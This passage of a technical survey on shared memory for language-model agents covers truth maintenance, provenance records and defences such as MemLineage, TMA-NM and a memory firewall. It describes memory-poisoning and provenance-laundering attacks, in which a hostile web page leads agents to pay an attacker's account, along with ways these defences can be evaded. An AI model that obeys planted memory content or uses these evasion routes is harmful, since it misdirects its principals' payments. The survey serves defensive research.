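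That works while the original agent is still running and can send corrections. In the supplier example, A may have finished its task in March and left only the record, so nobody will tell B that the contract's number no longer holds. A shared memory for agents that come and go therefore has to hold the justifications itself. A single store makes this easier, and Malheiro and colleagues consider one system for all facts and justifications reasonable wherever a central design is possible. But relabelling entries in the store doesn't update copies already in an agent's context window.

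### The same idea in databases

Database engineers solved a similar problem with incremental view maintenance. A view is the result of a query, such as a list of unpaid invoices with each supplier's account number. A database can save that result to avoid running the query every time. When someone changes an account number, the database finds the rows of the saved list that depend on it and updates only those.

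The database still has the query, so it can replace 4471 with 6135 in the list, whereas Doyle's truth maintenance system can only withdraw the plan and leave an agent to write another. Most records that a language model writes have no stored query that could recompute them. A plan to pay whatever account is on file would work like a query, and storing such an instruction is probably better when the conclusion is simple enough to recompute.

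### PACMI's version for language-model agents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their memory system as a truth maintenance system for records in ordinary language, and name view maintenance as its counterpart in databases. PACMI stores records in a graph with typed links. A "supports" link runs from a record to a claim based on it, and a "used-by" link to a decision that used it.

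When new evidence arrives, PACMI uses a language model to compare it with up to six existing records. The model classifies each pair as a duplicate, a refinement, an update, a contradiction, compatible at a different time, or unrelated, and fixed rules then check the classification. Only an update or a contradiction can replace a record. PACMI then searches outward from the replaced record breadth-first, visiting everything one link away before anything two links away.

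Instead of IN and OUT, PACMI has four validity states. It ranks records for retrieval mainly by how close their meaning is to the question, measured by cosine similarity, and each state raises or lowers that score:

| State | Which records get it | Questions about the present | Questions about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Those the change doesn't reach | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Needs verification | Those reached by a "supports" link | +0.04 | +0.04 |
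| Historical only | Those reached by a "used-by" link | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | Those the new evidence directly replaces | −0.22 | +0.12 |

In the supplier example, A's record would be marked as superseded and B's plan as historical only, but the text of both would be kept. A payment agent would be less likely to retrieve them, and an auditor asking about March would be more likely to.

PACMI's published procedure lacks Doyle's check for whether a record has another good reason behind it. If several paths reach a record, PACMI gives it the state furthest from active. The record that the supplier wants euros would therefore need verification even though the invoice still supports it. PACMI can also miss a record that should change, because it never treats a record with an incoming link as the direct target of new evidence. If the supplier cancelled the invoice, B's plan would be wrong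 but the account record would still be correct, so the plan's state wouldn't change.

### What PACMI's test found

Wang and colleagues wrote 100 cases, 20 in each of five areas such as personal profiles, finance and work projects. Each case has six records and one piece of new evidence that replaces the first record. The first record supports the second, and the third has used the second. The other three records should stay active, including one that resembles the replaced record but doesn't depend on it.

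Each case comes with three questions, making 300 in all. One asks about the present, one about the past, and one wrongly assumes that the old fact still holds, for example by treating London as the home of a user who has moved to San Francisco. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Memory | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
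| Search by similarity and recency | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Model rewrites records in place | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Supersession without a cascade | 0.97 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Linked notes, in the style of A-MEM | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PACMI | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

PACMI made 3 errors and the A-MEM-style memory made 29, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Rewriting in place did the most harm to answers about the past. In one case the model changed the user's recorded profession from accountant to data scientist, and the agent then couldn't answer a question about what the user did before.

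These results are good evidence for keeping old records, but much weaker evidence for cascades. When Wang and colleagues turned off the cascade and left everything else running, errors rose only from 3 to 11. The system answered eleven questions correctly only with the cascade and three only without it, which gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The sample was small, and the same proportions over 600 questions would have given a p-value of about 0.004.

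Most of PACMI's lead came from a separate feature that none of the rival memories had. Before answering, a language model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact, and if so PACMI adds the correction to the prompt. Without this check, errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50, and PACMI's overall score fell to 0.83, below the A-MEM-style memory's 0.90, even though the cascade was still running. The check also accounts for 300 of the 400 extra model calls that PACMI made. Each rival made 100 or fewer extra calls.

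The cascade had little chance to help in this test. With only six old records and room for five items in the prompt, the agent saw the new evidence in 98.7% of cases and could usually work out what had changed. The measure of outdated reuse also counted only reuse of the record that the evidence directly replaced, so it might have missed answers that relied on an outdated plan. Chae and colleagues found a larger effect in their supply-chain simulation, where removing outdated conclusions raised accuracy by almost nine points.

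The most serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues annotated every dependency in advance. PACMI found all the affected records because the correct answer followed mechanically from those annotations, and they acknowledge that this shows only that the software works as designed. Every record downstream of a change was also meant to lose its active state, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI withdraws too much.

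### If the links are missing or wrong

Doyle and de Kleer could assume that the reasoner reported every inference along with its reasons, but a language model draws its inferences internally. The surrounding program can identify which records were in the prompt, but not which ones affected the answer or how much came from the model's training. For example, B might plan a payment partly from A's record and partly from a general expectation that suppliers keep the same bank.

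One way to link a conclusion to its reasons is to ask the model which records it used. The model may leave some out, so a correction is less likely to reach conclusions further along a chain. If agents record each link with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, a correction reaches a conclusion five links away only 59% of the time. The conclusions it misses stay active, and a reader who trusts the system to withdraw unsupported conclusions may be less likely to check them.

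The alternative is to link each new record to everything that was in the prompt. This misses fewer dependencies but adds many false ones. Suppose a plan really depends on two records, the prompt held 20, and each record has a 1% chance of being corrected in a given month. The plan's chance of losing its support that month is about 2% if it is linked only to the two records it depends on, and about 18% if it is linked to all 20.

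Even accurate links can lead to too many withdrawals, because a record may depend on a fact in a way that the correction doesn't affect. This was true of most downstream records in Chae and colleagues' simulation. A cascade also magnifies the effect of a bad correction. If the store lets C's web page overrule the contract, it also withdraws every plan based on the contract, so an attacker could stop a company's payments without getting the company to accept a false number.

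PACMI's "needs verification" state is a sensible response to this, because an agent can still find the record but is warned to check it first. The work then shifts to checking, which could be heavy if a record has hundreds of dependents. Doyle himself later argued for selective revision. In *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, Doyle and Wellman (1990) hold that a planner should revise part of a large plan only when the expected benefit justifies the effort of finding and revising it. By that standard, a store should recheck B's payment plan immediately but could wait to recheck a note about the supplier's preferred currency until someone needs it.

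### An experiment on link quality

Wang and colleagues propose the most useful next test, which is to run the same cascade with correct links, links inferred by a language model, and links deliberately corrupted at known rates. Missing and false links should be varied separately because they cause opposite errors. For instance, one set of runs could delete 10%, 25% and 50% of the true links, and another could add false links in the same proportions.

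The store would need thousands of records, so that the new evidence often doesn't reach the prompt. Some dependent records should have a second justification, and others should remain true despite the correction. The questions should require agents to act on derived records, for example by paying an invoice from a stored plan. Researchers could then count the wrong payments and the sound plans that the cascade withdrew. They could compare these counts with those from a store that has no cascade but checks for conflicts before each action.

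The corrupted links would show how much error a cascade can tolerate, and the inferred links would show how much error models introduce. If a cascade prevents more harm than it causes even with links inferred by models, shared memories should have one. If it helps only when the links are nearly perfect, designers should use it only for links that ordinary software can record exactly, such as the link between a payment plan and the account field it copies a number from, and have agents check everything else before acting on it.

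## What a provenance record must contain

A truth maintenance system can withdraw B's plan only if the store links the plan to A's record. The link alone doesn't show whether A read a contract or a web page, when it did so, or whether anybody checked. Web engineers and database theorists have developed detailed ways to describe where data comes from, but most of these methods assume that whatever produces a piece of data can also report what went into it, which language models often can't do.

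### A source field, a graph and a protected log

The simplest way to keep provenance is a source field, an extra column with a value such as "signed contract". A derivation graph links each record to everything its writer made it from and everything other writers later made from it. The third way is a log that lists every event in order and is protected against later editing.

Provenance records usually rely on hashes to reveal tampering. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. Each entry in a hash-chained log includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so an outsider needs a copy of a recent hash to detect the change. A digital signature on an entry adds evidence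 that the entry came from the holder of a particular key.

| Question | Source field | Derivation graph | Hash-chained log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did A read? | Yes | Yes | If entries name their inputs |
| Which plans rest on A's record? | No | Yes | Only by searching the whole log |
| Would a plan survive without the contract? | No | If links show which sources work together | Only if entries hold the same links |
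| What did the store hold on 20 May? | No | If records and links carry dates | Yes, by replaying the log |
| Did anyone alter the history later? | No | No | Yes |

A source field is enough for a list of facts that each come from one document and never change. Correcting derived records requires a graph. The protected log matters most in a dispute, when the company that produces the history may have a reason to edit it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do, and none of the tracing systems it compares reported this kind of protection. A store can combine a graph with a log, as in MemLineage, a design for agent memory described by Ding and colleagues.

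### The supplier example in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a contract or a record. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or software.

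Here is the supplier example in PROV's own notation, leaving out the lines that declare each item and using the same dates as before:

```
used(readContract, contract)
wasGeneratedBy(account4471, readContract, 2026-03-03T10:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(readContract, agentA)
wasDerivedFrom(account4471, contract)

used(planPayment, account4471)
wasGeneratedBy(plan, planPayment)
wasAssociatedWith(planPayment, agentB)
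wasDerivedFrom(plan, account4471)

used(readPage, webPage)
wasGeneratedBy(account9020, readPage, 2026-04-10T10:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(readPage, agentC)
wasDerivedFrom(account9020, webPage)

used(checkRegistry, registryEntry)
wasGeneratedBy(account6135, checkRegistry, 2026-06-02T10:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(checkRegistry, agentD)
wasDerivedFrom(account6135, registryEntry)
wasInvalidatedBy(account4471, checkRegistry, 2026-06-02T10:00:00)
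wasInvalidatedBy(account9020, checkRegistry, 2026-06-02T10:00:00)
```

An auditor can follow the derivations back from the plan to A's record and then to the contract, and a program that handles corrections can follow them forward from the contract to the plan.

PROV's distinction between "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" is important for agents. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used that paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an agent uses every record in its prompt, but its answer may derive from only a few of them. W3C deliberately left open how to decide which ones.

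In PROV, invalidation marks the end of an entity, after which no activity may use it. If the log shows that an agent used account4471 in July, after it was invalidated, the provenance record breaks PROV's rules and software can flag the payment. The entity's text can still exist after invalidation. PROV also has a relation called revision, for a new version that keeps much of the old content. It covers both a corrected misprint and a change of bank, so an auditor would need another field to tell them apart.

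PROV can also describe the provenance of provenance by grouping statements into a named bundle with its own author. If D wrote the last six lines above about its own work, a bundle would show that, and a reader could treat them with more caution than lines written by the bank's software.

PROV has no relation for one record supporting or contradicting another, so the example does not record that 4471 and 9020 conflict. Wang and colleagues add both relations in their survey. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), which extends PROV to workflows run by AI agents, notes that earlier extensions for multi-agent systems predate such workflows and lack their core concepts.

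### Where, why and how

Databases allow a more exact account because a query specifies how each result follows from the stored rows. *Why and Where* (Buneman and Tan) sets out an approach to computing provenance for query results, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares the three main kinds of provenance that researchers have since developed.

Suppose a query produces the line "pay the next invoice to 4471" from three stored rows:

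- x: the contract gives the account as 4471.
- y: the contract is still in force.
- z: the invoice itself asks for payment to 4471.

The query returns the line if x and y both hold, or if z does.

Where-provenance identifies the cells from which the database copied a value. The digits 4471 came from the account columns of x and z. None of them came from y, so where-provenance omits y, although the first route to the payment depends on y.

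Why-provenance lists sets of rows that are each enough to produce the result. Database researchers call these sets witnesses, and here they are {x, y} and {z}. Lineage, an older and cruder notion, merges them into the single set {x, y, z}, which doesn't show that z is enough on its own.

How-provenance also records how the rows combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial, with multiplication for rows that the query needs together and addition for alternative routes. The payment line has the polynomial

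x·y + z

To withdraw the contract's number, set x to 0:

0·y + z = z

The line stays, but only because the invoice supports it. If someone then finds that the invoice is forged, z also becomes 0 and the line has no support left, even though the contract is still in force.

The same polynomial can be used to answer other questions by changing the values and the meanings of the two operations. Replacing each row with 1 gives the number of routes, 1·1 + 1 = 2. For probabilities, multiplication means "both are true" and addition means "at least one is true". If the three rows are independent and have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5, the line has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.9·0.95)(1 − 0.5), or about 0.93. Without x, the probability falls to 0.5.

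Green and colleagues proved that, for queries that select, join, project and merge tables, filling values into the polynomial gives the same answer as rerunning the query on rows labelled with those values. This holds for values from any commutative semiring, a structure in which addition and multiplication obey a few familiar laws. The database can therefore compute the polynomial once and reuse it whenever trust in a source changes.

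An example in "Provenance Semirings" shows why lineage isn't enough. Two results have the same lineage, {r, s}, but their polynomials are 2s² + r·s and 2r² + r·s. If r turns out to be untrustworthy, the first result remains, with the polynomial 2s², and the second disappears.

### The same sets in truth maintenance

De Kleer's assumption-based system would give the payment line the label {x, y} or {z}, the same as its why-provenance. You can turn a polynomial into a label by ignoring the counts and powers, treating each term as a set, and dropping any set that contains a smaller one. For example, 2s² + r·s becomes {s}, because s alone is enough to derive the result.

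The polynomials are also calculated in the same way as de Kleer's sets. The earlier plan to pay 6135 in euros, which needed the registry (R) and either the contract (K) or the invoice (I), has the polynomial R·(K + I) = R·K + R·I. Those two terms match the two sets that de Kleer's system found before it discarded {R, K} as contradictory. The polynomials have no operation for discarding contradictory sets. They also have no subtraction, so they can't express Doyle's out-lists, in which one record holds only while another doesn't.

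*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) likens the items that truth maintenance systems link together to PROV entities. It uses assumption sets over that kind of provenance to find what a refuted piece of information affects and to pass confidence along the chain.

The sets are enough to decide what to withdraw, and a memory store rarely needs the full polynomial. But it does need to record which sources jointly support an entry and which are alternatives, which a flat list of parents doesn't show.

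### When a language model writes the sentence

Because a language model leaves no query behind, the store has to record the sources when the model writes.

A single source field is often not enough for this. Zep (2026), describing its own product in *How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory*, gives three reasons:

- One fact can come from several sources. A hospital's agent retrieves "Patient has a penicillin allergy", which a model wrote from a clinical record, a lab report and something the patient typed into a chat. The sentence matches none of them word for word, so a text search can't recover where it came from.
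- Entities merge. Once the system decides that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person, a pointer attached to one of them no longer covers facts that came from the other.
- New data invalidates old facts. A pointer to the original source doesn't show what later replaced the fact, or when.

Zep calls each stored source an episode. Every fact carries a list of the episodes that first produced it, repeated it or invalidated it. When two entities merge, the new entity inherits the episodes of both. A developer can label an episode once, for instance as verified, and software can read that label on every fact derived from that episode.

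If a fact has two verified sources and one unverified, its label holds both "verified" and "unverified", and the application has to decide whether one verified source is enough or all must be verified. Zep points out that the safe choice depends on the fact. A doctor should take even an unverified allergy seriously, but should operate only if every source for the patient's consent is verified.

This is a clear improvement on a source field, but a flat list doesn't record which sources are needed together. Removing a fact only when it has no remaining source works for the allergy, where each source is sufficient alone. Suppose instead that a fact has the support x·y + z, meaning it needs either both x and y or z alone, and the list holds x, y and z. If an operator deletes x and z, the rule keeps the fact because y remains, although the polynomial is now 0. Doyle's method avoids this by recording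 a separate justification for each argument.

Another limit matters more after an attack. When the operator deletes an episode, any fact that Zep invalidated because of it stays invalidated. If C's web page caused the system to retire 4471, deleting the page wouldn't bring 4471 back. Doyle's system would restore the fact automatically.

### How often the links are right

The Zep article doesn't report how accurate Zep's links are. Wang and colleagues classify links by how they arose. Software records some as events happen, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest when describing its own work. They consider declared links the weakest, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or omit one it did.

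*Memory Is a Derivation* measures how often such citations fall short. The researchers took 400 records that models had written from two sets of long conversations and checked whether the cited passages supported each record. The passages were not enough for 42.5% of records in one set and 51% in the other. When the researchers added as many as 12 passages from earlier in the conversation, they found the missing support in about 60% of those cases, so most of these records were supported by the conversation but had incomplete citations.

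Between 17% and 21% of all the records remained unsupported. In one, the history described a woman's social network as supportive and separately mentioned her hope of founding a sports academy, but the model wrote that the network supported the academy. This record would pass a check that each part of the sentence has a source, even though no source connects the two parts.

Models produced most of the labels for this audit, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample. The search was limited to 16 passages per record, so it may have missed support for some of the records counted as unsupported. Even so, an operator shouldn't rely on a writer's own citations to decide which records to withdraw.

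### Nine fields

Wang and colleagues recommend that each write carry its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, method of transformation, confidence and update history. Records in a shared memory that has to handle corrections seem to need at least nine fields. The table shows them for A's record after D's check, assuming the supplier changed banks on 1 May.

| Field | A's record | Question that fails without it |
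|---|---|---|
| Content | The supplier's account is 4471 | What did later agents read? |
| Writer | Agent A, session of 3 March | If A proves faulty, which other records need review? |
| Origin channel | Signed contract, from the company's files | Could an outsider have supplied this? |
| Parents | The contract's payment clause, copied | What falls if the contract is withdrawn? |
| Time held | 1 March to 1 May | Which account was correct on 20 April? |
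| Time recorded | Written 3 March, retired 2 June | What would a payment agent have found on 20 May? |
| Check performed | D, against the bank's registry, 2 June | Does this rest on verified evidence? |
| Status | Superseded by the record of 6135 | May an agent pay this account today? |
| Reason for last change | Supplier changed banks | Does anyone need to recover earlier payments? |

The parents field should group sources that together support an entry. It should also record whether the writer copied the sources, summarised them or inferred something from them, and whether software or a model supplied each link. The list leaves out confidence because a reader can estimate it from the other fields, and a number that a model made up when writing the entry is hard to check later.

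The two times are easy to confuse. Cheney and colleagues mention that in September 2008 Google News promoted an undated article about United Airlines nearly going bankrupt. The story was six years old, and investors who thought it was new sold the shares heavily. The date on which Google found the article was accurate, but investors needed the date on which it was first published.

"Check performed" has to name the checker and what it compared, because "verified" alone can mean very little. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, three models acting as checkers accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported records, depending on the model and the method. Asking the checkers to confirm four further details, all of them true, reduced one model's acceptance rate for valid records from 93.3% to 2.6% but barely changed another's.

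Recording the reason for the last change can keep a correction from being undone. Bry and Kotowski (2008), in *Reason Maintenance*, describe a wiki in which a rule adds the tag "needs revision" to any specification that nobody has revised. If a user decides that one page is an exception and removes the tag, the rule immediately puts it back unless the system has a record of the exception. Similarly, if an operator deletes 9020 from a shared memory without recording why, the next agent to visit C's web page writes it again.

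Ordinary software should fill in the writer, the channel and the time recorded, because an agent that has read a hostile page might follow the page's instructions about what to write. Signatures can then protect these fields, and a store can use the fields to limit what a record authorises.

Current memory products fall short of this list. Wang and colleagues found that none of the memory systems they reviewed fully supported handling conflicts or checking records against evidence. Some security tools did better by tracking how a memory affected the current run, but they didn't keep that history for later sessions.

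### What it costs to keep

The fields in a provenance record take up little storage. If a record has 20 parents and each identifier takes 16 bytes, its links take up 320 bytes, and a million such records need about 320 megabytes for links. Zep reports that recording links adds little overhead compared with the model calls that extract the facts. The raw sources can take up far more room, but many companies keep those anyway. None of this has to enter the model's prompt unless an agent requests it.

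Provenance written out in full, however, can grow as fast as de Kleer's labels. Cheney and colleagues note that the number of witnesses for a result can be exponential in the size of the database. A store can avoid this by keeping only the links in the graph and working out combinations when needed.

Privacy is hard to protect because provenance is often more sensitive than the record it describes. A record that a supplier is short of cash may be harmless inside a company but become sensitive once the store adds the name of the supplier's employee who revealed it. A store may therefore need to show a payment agent that a record came from a verified source without revealing who the source was.

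Hash-chained logs make erasure difficult, since removing an entry breaks the chain. A designer can keep the personal data elsewhere and put only its hash in the log, but short data is easy to guess from its hash. Anyone could hash all 10,000 four-digit account numbers and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes the random value along with the data. The log still shows that a record existed on a certain date, which could itself be revealing.

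### Complete histories of false claims

If the contract had a misprint, A's record would be false even with all nine fields filled in correctly. Every link would lead to the right document, and a hash chain would preserve the mistake. The polynomials have the same limit, since they show which conclusions follow if certain sources are right, but not whether those sources are right.

Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between influence and support. A complete trace can show that a false record caused an agent to act, but this doesn't make the record evidence for anything. A long history can make a bad claim look better supported than it is, because a number that has passed through four agents has more provenance than one that D looked up a minute ago.

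The provenance can also be false. D could record a registry check that it never made, or one in which it read the wrong supplier's entry. For a payment, the "check performed" field should therefore point to the registry's response, saved by the software that made the request, so that the next agent can compare the digits itself.

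## The view that origin limits what a record may authorise

The rules described so far help determine which account number to believe. Security researchers ask instead what a record may authorise an agent to do. On their view, C's 9020 can stay in the store, and an agent may quote it or treat it as a reason to check the registry. But no agent may send money to 9020 because of a web page that anyone could have written. This holds however plausible the page looks, so the company doesn't have to find out whether its author was honest.

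### The root in information-flow control

The idea comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that labels each piece of data and works out the labels of everything computed from it. Kenneth Biba applied it to trustworthiness in 1977, with the rule that a result is no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input.

A company can't run on that rule alone, because nobody could ever act on an email from outside. Working systems therefore allow endorsement, which means deliberately treating information as more trustworthy than its sources. However, an attacker could gain control of the endorsement. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow*, proposed a condition called transparent endorsement, which forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. For example, if a bidder in a sealed auction can't read a rival's encrypted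 bid but can turn it into a slightly higher one, the auctioneer shouldn't accept the result as the bidder's own. Cecchetti and colleagues combined this condition with robust declassification, which *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) explains informally as requiring that an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches.

Designers of agent memory have mostly borrowed the principle that low-trust data may not gain trust on its own. Some earlier defences for agents, including CaMeL and Fides, which Margalit and colleagues cite as precedents, attach trust labels to values and check them before a tool call. But these defences were built for a single session, and an attacker can plant a record in one session that takes effect in a later one.

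### How a record loses its origin

Laundering is the loss of a record's untrusted origin. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways it happens:

- An agent summarises untrusted content and stores the summary as its own note.
- A trusted tool returns content that came from an untrusted source.
- Several untrusted records repeat a claim until it looks confirmed.

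When language models summarise outside content into memories, they very often misstate where it came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or a confirmation. With one small model, on tasks adapted from the security benchmark AgentDojo, this happened in 99% of the malicious cases, although only 8% of those cases led to the unauthorised action. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a memory store is free of mislabelled records, which could still mislead a more easily persuaded agent.

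Laundering can happen without an attacker. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design that labels individual claims, gives the example of an agent later treating a statement about one person as a fact about another.

### MemLineage's signatures and links

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, argue for tracking what each record was derived from. Every writer signs its records with a private key, and a tamper-evident log keeps a trace of each record even after deletion. But an agent that summarises a hostile page can still give the summary a valid signature, so MemLineage also links each new record to the records that influenced it and gives each link a weight, w, between 0 and 1.

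Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content. A new record c takes the worst level among its parents p whose links exceed a threshold, τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Before a sensitive action such as a payment, MemLineage checks where the important details came from. A policy might require the payee's account to come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user. If the agent proposes an account from a web page, the system can refuse the payment, ask the user, or substitute the account from the trusted bill.

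In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, while the full MemLineage system stopped all three and allowed all four harmless tasks. These tests used no live model, so they mainly show that the software follows its rules. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

Checking individual details preserves much more useful work than blocking any action that has untrusted text nearby. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. None were completed under the blanket rule. Nine were completed under the detailed check, which also blocked every value the attacker supplied. Their test program provided the labels for the trusted values, but a company would have to get those labels from its banking and invoicing systems.

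MemLineage's weak point is that it treats a record as trusted when no link exceeds the threshold. Suppose τ is 0.3 and a language model estimates the weights in a chain of summaries that starts from a hostile page. If it gives the first link 0.9 and each later link 0.7 times the one before, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so the fifth summary counts as trusted. An agent that omits a parent has the same effect.

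Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on records without parents. It also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the user had stored the instruction directly. Another option is to give every record in the prompt a weight of 1. The untrusted label then never fades, but one web page in a prompt restricts everything the agent writes from that prompt.

### TMA-NM's labels and promotion rule

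Louck thinks links are the wrong basis for authority because laundering can break them. In Louck's design, TMA-NM, ordinary software outside the model labels each record when it is written, according to the channel it came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may authorise actions, an agent's own notes may inform actions but not authorise them, and content from untrusted sources has no authority.

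Rewriting a record can't raise its trust label, because the new record inherits the lowest trust among its inputs. The same rule applies to tool results. If D looked up the supplier in the bank's registry using an identifier from C's web page, TMA-NM would treat the result as untrusted. This is sensible, since the page could have given the identifier of the attacker's own company.

An untrusted value can gain authority only if at least two independent trusted parties, such as an internal registry and the bank, confirm it, or if the user approves the specific action. Each approval names the tool, the value and the amount, and can be used only once, so an agent can't get approval for one account and then pay another.

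In the supplier example, this stops a payment to 9020 unless two trusted parties or the user confirm it. It allows a payment to 6135 based on the registry alone, because the rule of two applies only to values that come from untrusted records. But it also allows a payment to 4471, since the contract is a trusted source too. TMA-NM has no rule for deciding which trusted record is current.

The published algorithm has two other awkward results. It checks only for untrusted records, so it would allow B's plan to pay account 4471, even though an agent's notes are supposed only to inform. And if C's web page had correctly given 6135, the algorithm, read literally, would require a second confirmation for a number that the registry could have authorised alone. An attacker could therefore delay a company's payments by publishing its suppliers' real account numbers.

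### The three theorems

Louck states three theorems about whether an untrusted record can cause a sensitive action without the required confirmation or approval:

- **Insufficiency:** It can if the system decides from a record's content or from links that depend on the content.
- **Necessity:** It can if the system doesn't fix labels at the time of writing.
- **Sufficiency:** It can't if the system fixes labels at writing and promotes records only by the rule above.

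A model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, verified these results in a small model with three record slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. The sufficiency theorem held in all 3,270 reachable states. Louck also found a condition that implies safety and remains true after every step. The checker confirmed this for the small model, and an argument by hand extends it to stores of any size.

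The insufficiency theorem is too strong as worded, because a system that refuses every action is safe whatever it bases its decisions on. The more useful claim is that a system covered by the theorem can't be both safe and practical, and Louck has some evidence for this. In a test on three models, a language model scored memories for maliciousness. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action also let through 26% of laundering attacks. Reducing that share to below 5% meant blocking two thirds of legitimate actions.

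The necessity theorem shows that TMA-NM fails without its labels, which leaves open whether a different design could manage without them.

The sufficiency theorem depends heavily on how the model represents laundering. In the model, paraphrasing a record changes its text and links but not its label. In a real store, some program has to carry the label from the web page to the agent's note, which requires tracking what the agent read. TMA-NM therefore needs a record of inputs, much as MemLineage does. The main difference is that TMA-NM takes the worst label among the inputs, while MemLineage ignores weak links and trusts a record if no other links remain.

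Louck presents TMA-NM as an application of Cecchetti and colleagues' theory, but the connection is loose because the theory's conditions tie trust to secrecy, and TMA-NM has no secrecy labels.

### Testing TMA-NM on eight models

Louck compared five approaches on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from six companies. The first two columns of figures give the attack success rate.

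| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage checks | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Content scoring stopped the direct attack, but against laundering it did no better than having no defence. The lineage checks blocked laundering through repeated untrusted claims, but laundering through summaries and trusted tools each succeeded about 70% of the time, so the average attack success rate across the three was 47%. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts by each method, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2%.

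The rival defences are Louck's own simplified versions. The one based on MemLineage trusts a record when its origin is unclear, as MemLineage does by default. Louck also tried the opposite default on three of the models. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. TMA-NM's clearest advantage is therefore in how it handles tools.

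The last column counts only legitimate actions that had the required confirmations. TMA-NM required user approval for every legitimate action that rested on unconfirmed, untrusted information. How much this would slow a company down depends on how often two trusted sources are available, which Louck hasn't measured. In a separate study on the same models, removing the promotion route kept attacks at zero but cut utility from 96% to 77%, while removing the labels brought attacks back to the undefended level.

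Louck also tested TMA-NM on top of Mem0 with six models. Poisoning succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it, and both versions allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The provenance labels survived Mem0's rewriting because TMA-NM keeps them in its own log. This is a good reason to store provenance separately from text that a model can edit.

The main experiment assigned the labels correctly, so the rule predicts a result near zero. Tests in which trusted parties are themselves compromised are more informative. On three models, attacks failed with one compromised party but succeeded in 67% of attempts with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and more for large payments or password changes.

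### A firewall that matches authority to risk

The provenance-preserving memory firewall, a defence by Xu and colleagues, grades both sources and actions. It ranks sources, from least to most trusted, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each claim in a memory gets no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the platform has recorded a specific approval.

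| Action | Minimum authority |
|---|---|
| Search or read | External |
| Open a saved workflow or account | User history |
| Send, post or delete | User-confirmed |
| Pay or book | User-confirmed |
| Change a password | User-confirmed |

Under this policy, D's registry check could not release a payment until a person confirmed it, whereas TMA-NM would allow the payment immediately. The firewall protects better against a compromised registry but requires more approvals.

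On 30 synthetic attacks, memories written by a 14-billion-parameter model led to the unauthorised action 93% of the time, and the firewall stopped every attack. On a larger set built from 726 recorded AgentDojo runs, a content filter let through 52% of attacks, while the firewall let through none. The firewall also allowed every legitimate action in the synthetic set, but the test had already supplied user confirmations for those actions.

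Tests of the separate parts support keeping labels outside the text and enforcing them. When the researchers put the source in the memory's wording but left out the check before actions, attacks on one synthetic set succeeded 97% of the time. When they kept the check but had no reliable labels, it blocked all the attacks in that set but also all the legitimate actions. When they asked a language model to infer a memory's origin from its text, a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive one let through 98% of attacks.

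Missing labels did much less harm than false ones. With 20% of the provenance missing, no attack succeeded and 81% of legitimate actions still went through. When the researchers forged confirmations at a rate of 10%, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When they marked actions as less risky than they were at the same rate, 11% of attacks succeeded.

### Limiting the influence of any one record

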